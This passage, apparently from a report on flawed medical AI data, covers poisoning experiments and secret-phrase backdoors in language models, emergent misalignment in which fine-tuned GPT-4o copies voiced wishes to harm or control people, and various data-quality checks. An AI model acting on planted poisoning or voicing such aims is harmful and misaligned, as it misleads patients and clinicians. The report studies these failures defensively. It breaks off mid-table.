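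Ouyang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with such a general claim. Of their 6,000 training examples, 1,500 were wrong health answers, three times the upper end of Abtahi and colleagues' range, yet the grader found no dangerous answers from the trained model. The other 4,500 examples were correct answers that could offset the wrong ones, whereas an attack that uses a secret phrase meets no such resistance because the correct examples don't contain the phrase.

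If 250 web pages falsely describe a drug as safe in pregnancy and another 250 correctly warn against it, half of the relevant pages are false. If the training data then grow twentyfold but the number of false pages stays the same, there will be 5,000 correct pages and only 4.8% of the relevant pages will be false. With a backdoor, all 250 documents that contain the secret phrase link it to the same behavior, however much the other data grow. The number of planted documents is therefore a good guide to how dangerous a backdoor is, but for a false belief, the share of false text on the same subject probably matters more.

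The difference is very small for an obscure drug, because larger collections may add few correct pages about it. Specific drug names were among the rarest of the medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common.

When Alber and colleagues estimated the danger to larger models, they assumed that it depends on the share of training text that is false. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 false articles. That is 20 times the 2,000 in their own experiment, because Llama 2 trained on 20 times as much text. If only the number of false articles mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same number of false medical articles in training collections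 of very different sizes, which none of these experiments did.

### How bad medical advice affects other behaviour

Training on wrong medical answers can also change what a model does outside medicine. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 questions, most unrelated to health, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

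Copies trained on wrong advice often expressed a wish to harm or control people, or recommended something illegal or unethical, while copies trained on correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make quick money, one copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour to other subjects emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle errors when they check training data.

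To find the cause, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after training on wrong advice. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies made such answers less common.

A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned from its original training text how malicious characters talk. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes it imitate such a character in general, instead of teaching it thousands of separate medical errors. This would explain why the effect extends to subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

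The share of bad advice also matters. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on finance, the copies gave no malicious answers when up to half of the training examples were wrong. With obvious errors, 9.5% of answers were malicious when 75% of the examples were wrong, and 22.5% when 90% were wrong. With subtle errors, the rates at the same two shares were 5.0% and 38.9%.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that two smaller models showed negligible misalignment after training on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. When risky financial advice replaced the medical advice in the same mixture, one of the two models gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 percentage points).

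The choice of bad examples also matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another selection of 5% led to them 20% of the time. Because the selections were the same size, neither the number nor the share of bad examples can explain the difference.

### How far the results apply to real systems

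Both Alber and colleagues and Souly and colleagues trained models much smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. Larger models have seen more correct medical text, which may help them resist false claims, but they also learn more from each example. Yang and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were safer in fine-tuning. GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was about as vulnerable as the version with 7 billion. However, the GPT models seemed more resistant than the Llama 2 models. These experiments don't show how much harm 0.001% of false text would do in a leading model.

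Developers also train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot, which might remove some of the harm. Alber and colleagues tried three remedies after poisoning. They told the model to follow the best evidence and avoid harm, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. But nobody had trained these models to follow instructions, so telling them to avoid harm was unlikely to work. For the model with 0.001% false text, harmful output had risen by only about 5 points, so a remedy could have removed much of that increase without the reduction being statistically significant.

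Other results are more encouraging. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that changed the language, though they didn't test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The same number might not correct a model's errors about a drug, because a model can stop giving malicious answers and still give the wrong dose, especially if the new examples don't mention the drug.

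Filtering is another reason real systems may be safer. Alber and colleagues put false text straight into the training data, so 0.001% is the share that remains after any filtering. An attacker would have to publish more false text to reach that share despite a developer's filters. Also, most mentions of the medical topics in The Pile came from PubMed, a medical research database that is much harder to add to than the open web. But a false article that reads like research could get past a filter that looks for badly written pages. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks the model's answers against a database of medical facts.

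When developers find bad examples, correcting them may work better than removing them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. The study either deleted a quarter of the bad examples or replaced their answers with correct ones. Correcting them reduced emergent misalignment more than deleting them did. Rewording the answers without correcting the advice brought no clear benefit, so the improvement probably came from the correct medical content.

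Accidental errors are probably less harmful than the same amount of planted text, because they tend to differ from one another. In the earlier example of a rarely used drug, the 30 wrong pages outnumbered the 20 correct ones because they all gave the same dose. If they had given ten different doses, on three pages each, the correct dose would have been by far the most common. This protection fails when websites copy one another's mistakes. Real human data also seem less likely than planted errors to cause emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

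## Do false claims and AI-written records reach the next model?

False claims reach later models, but the route is often unclear. In the poisoning experiments, researchers put false text directly into the training data. Outside the laboratory, a false claim gets into training data only if it appears on web pages, in journals or in medical records that a developer collects. It can also reach a chatbot without being in the training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer.

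### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to find out whether chatbots would repeat it. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and pink eyelids, caused by blue light from screens. Her team introduced the name in a blog post on 16 March and later put two papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers post studies before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and claimed that the disease affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024), which describes an imaginary clinical trial, followed on 6 May.

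Anyone who read the trial report closely would have found signs that it was fake. It describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and sorts them into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from one to six. It lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and the University of Fellowship of the Ring among its funders. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one of the papers stated that it was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

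In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

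The claim then appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Their data linked darker circles to more screen time, so the invented disease fitted a real result. *Cureus* published the article on 27 November 2024 and retracted it on 30 March 2026. Any developer who collected it during those 16 months got a copy without a retraction notice.

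### Training or web search?

Osmanovic Thunström expected the claim to spread through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. But web search more likely explains the answers in April 2024. Developers usually collect training text months before they release a model, so the chatbots in use that April had probably finished most of their training before the first blog post appeared. A chatbot with web search could have found the post within days.

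Chatbots could still suggest the disease in 2025. By then, both explanations were possible, because newer models might have trained on the preprints or the *Cureus* article. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made the disease look more credible to chatbots, but no published test compares chatbots' answers with and without it.

To check whether a model learned about bixonimania in training, researchers can switch off web search and describe the symptoms again without naming the disease. If the model still names bixonimania, it must have learned the name in training. The question has to leave out the name because a model may answer as if a disease were real even if it never appeared in its training data, and some of the reported answers came from questions that named it. A log of the pages a chatbot opened would be evidence of web search. If the training data are public, researchers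 can also search them for the word. The strongest test would be to train a second copy of the model without the pages that contain it.

Several chatbots began to give correct answers after news reports exposed the hoax in April 2026, but this doesn't show where their earlier answers came from. A web search now finds articles that call the disease fake, so a chatbot could answer correctly even if its model had learned the false claim. Developers may also have corrected this one answer by hand. Without a test with web search switched off, the cause of the later false answers should be treated as unknown.

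### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

There is better evidence that AI models were trained on "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that began as an accident. Gizmodo reports that it may come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, printed in two columns. The person or software that digitized the page apparently read across the gap and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other.

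A translation error produced the same phrase again decades later. The written Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and ZME Science describes two papers with faulty translations from Persian. The phrase has since appeared in at least 22 papers, some of which the journals have corrected or retracted. Some of the writers probably got it from a chatbot, but others may have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation error.

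In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data. They examined the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and concluded that the phrase had probably entered through Common Crawl, a web archive, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. GPT-3 did not search the web, which rules out the main alternative explanation, that it found the phrase online while responding. Two later models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, also produced the phrase, and their developers may have used the same archive.

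A nonsense phrase is unusually easy to trace because few people would write it independently, so its presence in a model's output points to a small number of sources. A wrong dose is harder to trace because many people can make the same mistake, and a model can also produce it through faulty arithmetic. Even for the nonsense phrase, the conclusion about Common Crawl is an inference from what GPT-3 trained on. Nobody trained a copy of GPT-3 without the faulty pages to see whether the phrase disappeared.

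### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, but archived copies, news reports and summaries of the paper often stay online unchanged. If a model is trained on all of them, its training data will contain the claim more often than the retraction.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three models that anyone can download and run without web access. He chose 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave each model the title and abstract and asked directly whether the journal had retracted the article.

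| Model | Retracted articles recognised (of 161) |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models recognised the same 14 articles, whereas independent guesses at these rates would have produced about one such match in every two tests, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. Given titles and abstracts from other articles, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 usable answers. They had therefore learned something about a few retractions, but the details they gave were mostly wrong. For example, Gemma 3 gave fabricated data as the reason for retracting a paper on superconductivity, whereas the official notice mentions the origin of the materials and the reliability of the measurements.

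When a model answered "no", it often explained that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction. It may have relied only on the text in the prompt. If so, a different question might bring out more of what it learned in training, but Thelwall used only one wording. The articles he tested also came from many fields, so the rate for medical papers alone could differ.

People usually ask chatbots what a study found, not whether the journal retracted it. A 2025 study by Thelwall and others, which supplied the articles for the later test, suggested that models without web access might never account for retractions when answering such questions. A chatbot with web access can find a retraction notice, but only if it searches for one.

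### False claims in clinical notes

A language model can also repeat a false claim in text from a user. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The false claims came from social media discussions, 300 invented cases that doctors had checked, and real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a note in which a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet was told to "drink cold milk".

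Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that AI models accepted false claims more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. Larger models tended to resist false claims better, though with exceptions.

Clinical wording may explain only part of the difference. The researchers invented the false recommendations in the discharge notes and surrounded each one with accurate information about a real patient. Claims on social media are often familiar myths, and a model's training data may include many pages that refute them. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to put the same claim into both discharge notes and social media posts.

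In the study, the false claims were in the prompts, so the results don't show whether a model would learn the same claims in training. But if a model copies a false recommendation into a new summary, the patient's record then contains it twice, and, like an AI scribe's errors, it may end up in another model's training data.

### Why rare findings disappear from AI-written text

AI-written records can damage a later model even if every sentence in them is true, because rare findings may be missing. Suppose one in 5,000 real reports mentions a certain tumour. A model trained on them writes 5,000 new reports and, on average, mentions the tumour at the same rate. The chance that none of the new reports mentions it is (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example of the tumour to learn from and is unlikely to write about it. If each model is trained on the previous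 model's reports in this way, the chance that the tumour has disappeared after four rounds is about 69%.

In practice, models also favour common phrases over rare ones, which makes the loss faster. Researchers call the result model collapse.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical text and images in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They fine-tuned a language model on real reports and had it write an equal number of new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the new reports alone, and repeated this until they had four generations trained only on AI-written text. Because each generation started from a fresh copy, any decline had to come from the data.

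The researchers started with 216,307 chest X-ray reports. By the fourth generation, the number of different words had fallen from 12,078 to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the reports they sampled, but pneumonia and other common findings remained.

A larger model was trained on 1,000 notes about patients with glaucoma, an eye disease. Its vocabulary more than tripled, but most of the new words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who checked only vocabulary size would have thought the model was improving.

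### Reports and images from AI

The decline also occurred with real images. He and colleagues trained another model to write reports about 9,781 real chest X-rays. They used the same X-rays for every generation but trained each later one on the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The paper's figures for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, contradict each other. In one passage, the share of cases detected falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the last model finds a collapsed lung in 95.2% of all images, yet the paper also says this model classed 95.2% of images as normal. These can't both be true, so neither pneumothorax result is reliable. The overall pattern is more believable, because the variety of the text also fell sharply in the experiments without images.

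Two doctors then edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to change 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and an average of 87.6% of the text from the third and fourth generations. The first figure is also high, which suggests that these models wrote poor discharge summaries even when trained on real ones.

Artificial X-rays had similar weaknesses. The researchers trained one set of disease classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 artificial ones, then tested both on 500 real X-rays. The classifiers trained on artificial images had an AUROC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 artificial images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance. The imaginary patients also became less varied over the generations, with the share of men rising from 53% to 70%.

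### How much real data protects a model?

He and colleagues repeated the experiments with some real data in every generation. The table shows the results after four generations. Perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, was about 5.4 before any training on AI-written text. The last column shows how far the ages of patients in artificial X-rays had shifted from those of real patients.

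| Real data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Shift in patients' ages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

The first 25% of real data improved perplexity by far the most, but it did not improve the results for patients' ages, and the text still lost nearly all its variety. The model trained with 25% real reports used only 43 different words, even fewer than the 62 used by the model trained with none. A mixture that looks safe on one measure can therefore fail on another. He and colleagues conclude that at least 50% to 75% of the data may have to be real.

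Choosing the data carefully also helped. The researchers kept the AI-written reports that most resembled real ones and favored real reports that were far from the average, which are more likely to contain unusual findings. With 25% real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, still far too few for a radiologist. For X-rays, the selection improved image quality by 40%, almost to the level reached with 50% real data and no selection.

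Producing more AI-written text did not help. When the researchers increased the number of reports from 5,000 to 25,000 over the four generations, perplexity reached 346.6, worse than with the smaller set. The additional reports repeated the same narrow range of findings, so training on them reinforced the same mistakes.

Conditions in these experiments are harsher than in a real hospital. In the main tests, AI-written text replaced all the human text, and nobody corrected it before the next model was trained. Real records still contain years of notes by doctors, who can also edit what the software writes. Much of the text work used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and larger models may lose rare findings more slowly. He and colleagues cite a figure that 31.5% of US hospitals had already deployed generative AI. But these hospitals may still have mostly human-written records, so we can't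 infer from this figure how close any real training data is to the mixtures in the table.

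## Which checks catch a data flaw?

A check can catch a data flaw only if it uses information that the flaw hasn't affected. For example, the software read the child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kg. The dose of 660 mg passes a rule that allows up to 15 mg per kilogram, because 660 ÷ 44 = 15. A rule that compares the weight with the child's age would probably catch the error. Developers and hospitals can run such checks before training, before release and while a system is in use.

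### Range, unit and code checks

The simplest check tests whether each value is possible in a living person. Albu and colleagues recommend programming the data preparation step to delete impossible values and treat them as missing. This catches a creatinine of 88 mg/dL that should have been 88 µmol/L. It usually misses weights in pounds entered as kilograms, because a 44 lb child would be recorded as 44 kg, which is an ordinary weight for an older child. Comparing a child's weight with the same child's earlier weights catches more, but when Phan and colleagues did this with their first threshold, only about one in twelve flagged weights was actually an error.

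Some values that look impossible are real. A body temperature of 32 °C is expected when doctors are deliberately cooling an intensive care patient, but otherwise it may mean that a sensor has slipped. A heart rate of zero can come from an admission record with no real patient, or from a patient whom staff are resuscitating. Laboratories may report a very high D-dimer, a sign of blood clots, as ">7650" because the test can't measure any higher. A program that accepts only numbers turns this into a missing value, so the patients with the highest results appear untested.

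Software can misinterpret a code even after a check confirms that the code exists. In the QRISK2 case, every code in the records could have been valid, because the fault was in how the software matched the codes to the formula. Developers can find such faults by running invented patient records with known correct results through the whole program.

Ozonze and colleagues found 23 programs that automatically check the quality of patient records, 14 of them in real use. Fifteen looked for missing entries, and 12 checked whether values had the right form. A sepsis patient's record wrongly labelled "no sepsis" would pass both checks. One program required a score above 99.9%, while another accepted 90%.

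### When cleaning creates a new mismatch

Cleaning the training data can make a model worse if nobody cleans the live data in the same way. One research team found the value 29,999 in a quarter of its heart tracings and blanked it out before training. If a hospital ran the team's model without that step, the model would receive a value that was absent from its training data.

In a hypothetical example, 100 intensive care patients have a slipped sensor that reads 32 °C, and 5 of them die. Another 20 patients really are that cold, and 10 of them die. A model trained on the raw data learns that a reading of 32 °C carries a 12.5% risk of death (15 in 120). If researchers first remove the false readings by hand, the model learns a risk of 50%. But sensors still slip in live use, so the model assigns a 50% risk to all of the next 120 such patients, and five out of six alerts are false because they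 come from slipped sensors.

A mismatch between how missing values are filled in training and in live use can also hide illness. Suppose researchers recover missing blood results from paper charts for the training data, while the live program replaces missing results with the average. A very sick patient whose result is missing then appears to have an average one.

Albu and colleagues advise against manual corrections that software can't repeat in live use. They say it is sometimes best to leave an error in the data, so that the model can learn how unreliable a reading is. Where possible, an automatic rule that runs in both training and live use is better. For example, a rule could ignore a temperature that drops several degrees within a minute. No rule covers every future error, because updates to record software can introduce new bugs.

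### Tracing sources and times

Tracing means recording where each row or page came from and what happened to it. Hospital databases contain fictional patients for testing software, as well as false admissions created by faulty transfers from older systems. The engineers who extract the data can often identify these from internal lists, but researchers who receive only the finished table may not recognise them. When engineers link records from two systems, they can check that the dates of birth match.

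Tracing the sources of web text helps developers remove copies, retracted papers and AI-written pages. It shows where a claim came from but not whether it is true. The false claim about bixonimania, for example, came from both a blog and a peer-reviewed journal.

Timestamps need separate checks. In an example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse sees a patient at 8:20 but enters the observation at 10:13. If the extracted table contains only the 8:20 time, a test on past data gives the observation to a model that runs at 9:00, although in real use the nurse would not have entered it yet. One way to find such leaks is to feed the program data from a past admission in the order it arrived, and compare the results with those from the complete record. This works only if the system kept the time of entry. A large number of timestamps exactly on the hour suggests that it didn't.

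Developers can also train a trial model and see which inputs influence it most. If a history of bloodstream infection is the best predictor of a new one, that history may include the current admission. Neither test catches inputs that reveal a doctor's suspicion, such as the antibiotics in Epic's first sepsis model.

### Checking the labels

Experts who reread labels find errors that earlier checks missed. The benchmark *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find mistakes in clinical notes. Language technology researchers checked its cases first, and two clinicians then reviewed all of them.

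| Language | Cases with problems |
|---|---|
| English | 7.5% mislabelled (test set) |
| Chinese | 5% according to one clinician, 6.5% according to the other |
| Arabic | About 12% |

Some of these problems matter little. About 60% of the English labelling errors mixed up two similar categories, "management" and "treatment". In the Chinese cases, the most common complaint was about units of measurement, where mistakes can be dangerous. One reader may not be enough to find such problems. The share of Chinese cases with a problem was between 6.5%, if the clinicians' findings overlapped completely, and 11.5%, if they didn't overlap at all.

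Nobody can reread every record, so it matters which ones are sampled. In the earlier example of 100,000 records, 300 wrong labels were concentrated in a subgroup of 1,000 patients. A random sample of 1,000 records would contain about three wrong labels, so the data would look excellent. A sample of 100 records from the subgroup would contain about 30. Experts also can't correct a label if nobody wrote down the facts they need.

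Software can search all the records. A common method is to train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and list the cases where a confident prediction contradicts the label. This works well for scattered errors. In the subgroup, however, the model would learn a risk of 10%, so the 300 false "healthy" labels would look right and the 100 correct "sick" labels would look suspicious. Someone who trusted the software might change those 100 labels to "healthy" and erase the only accurate evidence of the disease. It is safer to check the labels against a separate source, such as the laboratory-based list that the Dublin researchers compared with their pregnancy records.

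Language models can check written notes for errors, but results are mixed. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on MEDEC, a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, about half of which contain one inserted error. Given only instructions, the models often missed errors, especially unusual ones and those involving many abbreviations. Adding ten random examples to the instructions helped them find more errors but caused more false alarms. Choosing the ten examples that most resembled the note cut false alarms by about 15%. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. But real records contain far fewer errors than MEDEC, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

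### Results by subgroup

Before release, developers can report sensitivity and false alarms separately for each group of patients. In the mammogram experiment by Stanley and colleagues, this check revealed the drop in sensitivity on Fujifilm images, but only because the test labels were correct and the researchers knew which group to examine.

Often nobody knows which subgroups to check, so reading a sample of the model's mistakes is a useful addition to any list of subgroups. Oakden-Rayner noticed the chest drains this way.

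Tests on small patient groups can fail to reveal a flaw. By the rule of three, a model that finds all 30 sick patients in a group could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. Testing many groups can produce false warnings. If developers test 40 groups and each has an independent 5% chance of looking worse by luck, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A warning from such a search needs a second test on new patients.

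### Tests that change one detail

Testers can also change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes as it should. The dose should stay the same if the tester writes a child's weight as 44 pounds instead of 20 kg. For a drug that the kidneys clear, the dose should usually fall if the tester adds severe kidney disease. The first kind of test doesn't require a known correct answer, since two different answers to the same case can't both be right.

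The experiments with ink on moles and left–right markers on X-rays were tests of this kind, and they produced some of the clearest evidence about AI image readers. The opioid study used the same method on text, varying the wording.

These tests don't catch a consistent error. The model that learned 6.8 mg per kilogram instead of 15 proposes about 136 mg whether the tester writes the child's weight in pounds or kilograms. Testers also have to think of the right detail to test. Testing the corner marker alone would have missed most of the clues that revealed which hospital an X-ray came from.

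### Models that people can read

Doctors who can read a model's rules or graphs can find patterns that no test score would reveal, as with pneumonia patients who had asthma. Someone who knows medicine has to check every rule and recognise the ones that make no sense. They will probably miss a wrong rule that sounds reasonable, and few people would read thousands of rules.

A chatbot's explanation of its answer offers less certainty, because it doesn't list every rule the model uses. It can still expose a contradiction, as it did in ChatGPT Health's answers about asthma.

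### Other hospitals and silent trials

Testing a model at another hospital can show whether it depends on local habits, machines or codes. The test at Michigan revealed the weakness in Epic's first sepsis model this way. But this kind of test can't reveal a flaw that both hospitals share, such as pulse oximeters that read too high for patients with darker skin.

A silent trial tests the complete system at the hospital that wants to use it, on live data with all its gaps, delays and conversion errors. Staff don't see the model's output, and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

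The results of a silent trial are also easier to interpret, because staff don't see the alerts and so the alerts can't change anyone's treatment. When staff do see them, a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the illness, and the alert then looks false.

A silent trial of a few weeks includes few patients from small groups. If the hospital in the earlier example admits 1,000 patients a month, about 10 belong to the subgroup and 4 of them are sick. The flawed model would miss all four, but four misses would hardly stand out among about 50 sick patients in total. A silent trial also doesn't show whether staff would respond to the alerts.

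### Dose limits outside the model

A fixed dose limit is a rule, in software separate from the model, that blocks any dose above a set maximum, whether the error came from false text, a wrong label or bad arithmetic. A limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose of paracetamol would have stopped the 2,000 mg that GPT-4o-mini approved. Pharmacists can read and correct such a rule, and retraining the model doesn't change it.

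A dose limit has to use reliable information. A maximum per kilogram fails if the recorded weight is wrong, so a second limit based on age is useful for children. The software also needs a minimum to catch doses that are too small, such as the 136 mg in the earlier example. Dose limits can't detect the wrong drug at a normal dose. To catch a weekly dose of methotrexate changed to a daily one, the software has to check the schedule too.

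Hospitals can't assume that their record software already has a rule against dangerous doses. Albu and colleagues note that some programs block such doses or display a warning, while others accept any number. The best evidence for adding rules comes from a system at Amazon Pharmacy that combines them with a model, but its comparison with standard models doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

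### Monitoring for change

Hospitals can monitor a system by tracking its inputs, its alerts and patients' outcomes, and investigating sudden changes. Kopanitsa found that worse performance was associated with missing and late data, so hospitals that count gaps and delays could notice a problem well before they have enough outcomes to measure accuracy.

Averages reveal some unit errors much better than others. Suppose 2% of creatinine results switch from mg/dL to µmol/L. An average of 1.0 rises to 0.98 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 88 = 2.74, which is easy to notice. If 2% of adult weights switch from kilograms to pounds, an average of 70 kg rises only to about 71.7 kg. If the weight error came from one ward, separate averages for each ward would make it easier to see. Comparisons also have to allow for normal patterns, since staff may record less at weekends.

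Monitoring for change can't catch a flaw that was there from the start, because a model that has always missed a subgroup will keep missing it at a steady rate.

### A filter based on known medical relations

Alber and colleagues built a filter that checks their models' answers using a knowledge graph, a store of known relations between medical terms, such as that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) explains that the filter marks any claim it can't verify against the graph as potential misinformation. False text in the models' training data can't affect the filter, because the relations in the graph are fixed.

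In a test with 1,000 random passages, the filter caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines sensitivity (S) with precision (P), the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2PS ÷ (P + S).

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × S ÷ (2S − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 ÷ (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80.

About four in five of the filter's flags in this test were right, but that share would fall if harmful answers were rarer. Suppose that only 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and that the filter wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 would be harmful, and the filter would wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900. Even if it caught all 100 harmful answers, fewer than one in ten of its flags would be right.

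| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 92 | 990 | 1,082 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,910 | 8,918 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 92 of the 1,082 flags, or about 8.5%, are right. In a test where about 31% of the passages were harmful, 80% of the same filter's flags could be right. If the filter wrongly flagged only 1% of sound answers, about 48% of its flags would be right even when harmful answers were rare.

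Whether 8.5% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged answers. Among the answers that pass, fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful, compared with one in 100 before filtering. That would be valuable if a flag only triggered another automatic check. If a doctor had to read every flagged answer, most of the answers they read would be harmless.

The filter also has limits. It may flag a true statement about a new drug because the graph doesn't include the drug yet. It can't confirm a dose if the graph records which drug treats which disease but not the amounts. It also misses an answer that should mention an ambulance but doesn't, because the omission creates no false relation to flag.

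### Comparing several models

Another check is to give the same case to several models and treat disagreement as a warning. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes a system that shows doctors all the answers instead of combining them into one. The demonstration used more than 30 language models. It listed a diagnosis as primary if at least 30% of the models gave it, as an alternative at 10% to 29%, and as a minority view below 10%.

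In one invented case, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, tiredness and a recurring fever. Four models gave four different diagnoses. One was familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, and a majority vote could have discarded that diagnosis. An invented case can't show that minority answers are often right. In a system of 30 models, a diagnosis from just one or two counts as a minority view, and doctors could end up with a long list of unlikely diseases.

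Across 12 invented cases, agreement between the models ranged from 48% for dementia with Lewy bodies to 95% for Behçet's disease and sarcoidosis. The paper presents MEDLEY as a demonstration, not a validated clinical tool. In a later review of data poisoning, Abtahi and colleagues suggest using it to detect poisoned models, for instance by having radiologists examine cases where a new version of a model disagrees with older ones. They describe all of these uses as theoretical and unvalidated, and nobody has assessed their cost or whether they would work in a clinic.

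Comparing models' answers can reveal a data flaw only if the models don't all share it. For example, some chatbots treated bixonimania, an invented disease, as real, so agreement among them would have been falsely reassuring. Comparing a new version of a model with an old one can also miss the flaw if both learned from the same flawed records.

A second model can also be trained to detect the first one's errors. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) added two small models to a network that sorts skin growths into seven types. One estimates whether the network's answer is wrong, and the other estimates whether the error confuses a harmless growth with a cancer or precancer. If both flag the answer, the system switches to the most likely type in the opposite category.

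This reduced dangerous mix-ups by 34.1% on skin images and by 12.6% on prostate tissue. About 145 mix-ups remained among the 1,512 skin images. These figures combine missed cancers with false alarms, so they don't show how many more cancers the system found. When the first program flagged an error, it was right 66% of the time on skin images and 49% on prostate tissue. Both programs use only the network's probabilities, so they would probably miss an error if a shortcut had made the network confident in it.

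### Review by clinicians

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch what other checks miss. A randomised trial in a children's emergency department tested how well this works for discharge summaries. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), which describes the trial's preprint, reports that researchers assigned 153 children to either an ordinary template or a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis included 117 children, 59 with ordinary documents and 58 with AI drafts.

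Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, but they caught some kinds of error much more often than others.

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Removed by doctors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
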